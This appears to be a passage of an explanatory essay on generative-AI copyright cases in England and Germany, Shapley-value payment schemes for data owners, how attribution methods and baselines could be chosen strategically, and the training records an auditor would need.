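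The court never decided whether the training infringed copyright. According to the law firm Katten, Getty dropped that claim because it had too little evidence that any training took place in the UK. Getty also withdrew its copyright claim about the generated images, because Stability had blocked the prompts that allegedly produced them.

Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy". Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) reports that the court accepted that an intangible electronic item can count as an "article" under this part of the law, but held that the model's weights weren't infringing copies. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that this was because the weights don't store the original works.

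In July 2026, the Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in another case brought by GEMA. The court also ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain a recognizable work. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling.

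The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because a model can memorize one work and not another. A popular chorus appears on many web pages, so a model is much more likely to memorize it than a photograph that appeared once in its training data. The evidence in Munich showed that particular lyrics could be recovered from the models. This doesn't show that a model contains a copy of everything it trained on, so a court would have to consider each work separately.

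The English and German courts were closer on who is responsible for the output. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with Getty's watermarks, and Getty claimed this infringed its trademarks. Stability argued that users had complete control over the images, but the court pointed to the company's responsibility for the model weights, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, adds that Stability was responsible because it had ultimate control over the training datasets.

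CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says that the court found "double identity" infringement (the use of an identical mark for identical goods or services) only for the iStock marks and only in version 1 models.

As in Munich, the parties argued about whether the prompts were realistic. Stability called Getty's prompts "contrived" and wanted proof that watermarks had appeared "in the wild", according to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*. The judge found that at least one user of certain early versions would have generated a watermark. A second article on Mondaq concludes that trademark claims of this kind will need evidence of how people use the model.

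Both legal questions remain open. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's copyright argument in November 2026. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in the same month, an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court.

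### Paying data owners by influence

GEMA only had to show that the models produced recognizable lyrics, not how much each song had influenced the models. The court then ordered OpenAI to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned, so that GEMA could calculate damages. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that GEMA also wants license fees for training.

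Some researchers would pay data owners according to influence instead. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) proposes dividing revenue among copyright owners by Shapley values, calculated from the probability that models trained on different owners' data would generate the same work. Owners could then be paid for a response their work influenced, even if none of their words appeared in it.

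Repeated content makes such payments easy to manipulate. Suppose two newspapers publish the same fact, and either article is enough to teach it to the model. Payments based on leave-one-out scores would give them nothing, while payments based on Shapley values would give each of them half. But if one newspaper republishes its article under another name, there are three interchangeable sources, and that newspaper's Shapley share rises to two-thirds.

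Most payments would also be tiny, because influence is usually spread over a huge number of documents. And influence doesn't match what copyright protects. An article can strongly affect a response by supplying a fact, but copyright covers the article's wording, not the fact.

### Choosing the method that suits the claim

The choice of attribution method would affect who gets paid. Given Chang and colleagues' results, an encyclopedia publisher would prefer keyword search, which is good at finding passages that state a fact, while the owner of text that only helps a model guess the fact would prefer TrackStar. A developer that wanted to pay as little as possible could use leave-one-out scores on a corpus full of duplicates, since removing one copy of a passage has little effect when other copies remain.

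The parties have similar freedom in choosing a baseline. In the court-case example, the fine-tuner could report that its training added only 4 points with a neutral prompt, and the deployer could report that its prompt added only 8 points to the base model. Both figures would be correct, but neither would include the 46-point interaction.

A court could limit this by fixing the method, the test prompts and the baseline before anyone sees the results. It could also require each side to disclose every method it tried, and to show that its chosen method can find documents planted in the training data of a smaller model.

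### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor with only chat access could test changes to the user's message but little else. Other questions need more records and access.

| Question | Records and access needed |
|---|---|
| Did the prompt cause the response? | The full prompt, retrieved documents, sampling settings and exact model version, with permission to run edited prompts many times |
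| Which training stage mattered? | The checkpoint from the end of every stage, including the base model |
| Which examples or rewards mattered? | Each stage's data and filtering rules, plus the responses and scores from reinforcement learning |
| Would the behavior have appeared without them? | The training code, settings and random seeds, and enough computing time to retrain |
| Who could have prevented it? | Dated test results, complaints and decisions, and the contracts between the companies |

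Developers have to save most of this before they know there will be a dispute. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany five months before the hearing in the GEMA case. GEMA had screenshots of the responses, but nobody can use screenshots to test how the model would have responded to a different prompt. In the Getty case, a claim ended because evidence about where the training took place was missing.

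Keeping a checkpoint from each stage takes little storage, since a model with 32 billion weights is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Some attribution methods require keeping the gradient from every update, which needs far more space. Each gradient is as large as the model, so 700,000 updates would fill about 45,000 terabytes. A developer could instead save occasional checkpoints with the optimizer's state and the order of the data, then recompute the gradients for whichever part of training an auditor wants to examine.

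An auditor can examine these records under a duty of confidentiality if developers object that they contain trade secrets. The Munich court issued two secrecy orders during the GEMA case.

Current laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, require only some of this. The European Union's AI Act requires them to document how they trained a model and where the data came from, and to publish a summary of the training content. Regulators can request the documentation and evaluate the model themselves. But a summary can't show whether a particular document affected a response. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It concerns catastrophic risks more than ordinary faults.

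Neither law requires a developer to keep a checkpoint from every stage or to find out which data caused a harmful response. They also don't give users or data owners a right to run attribution tests. A court can order a company to disclose records in a particular case, but only records the company kept.
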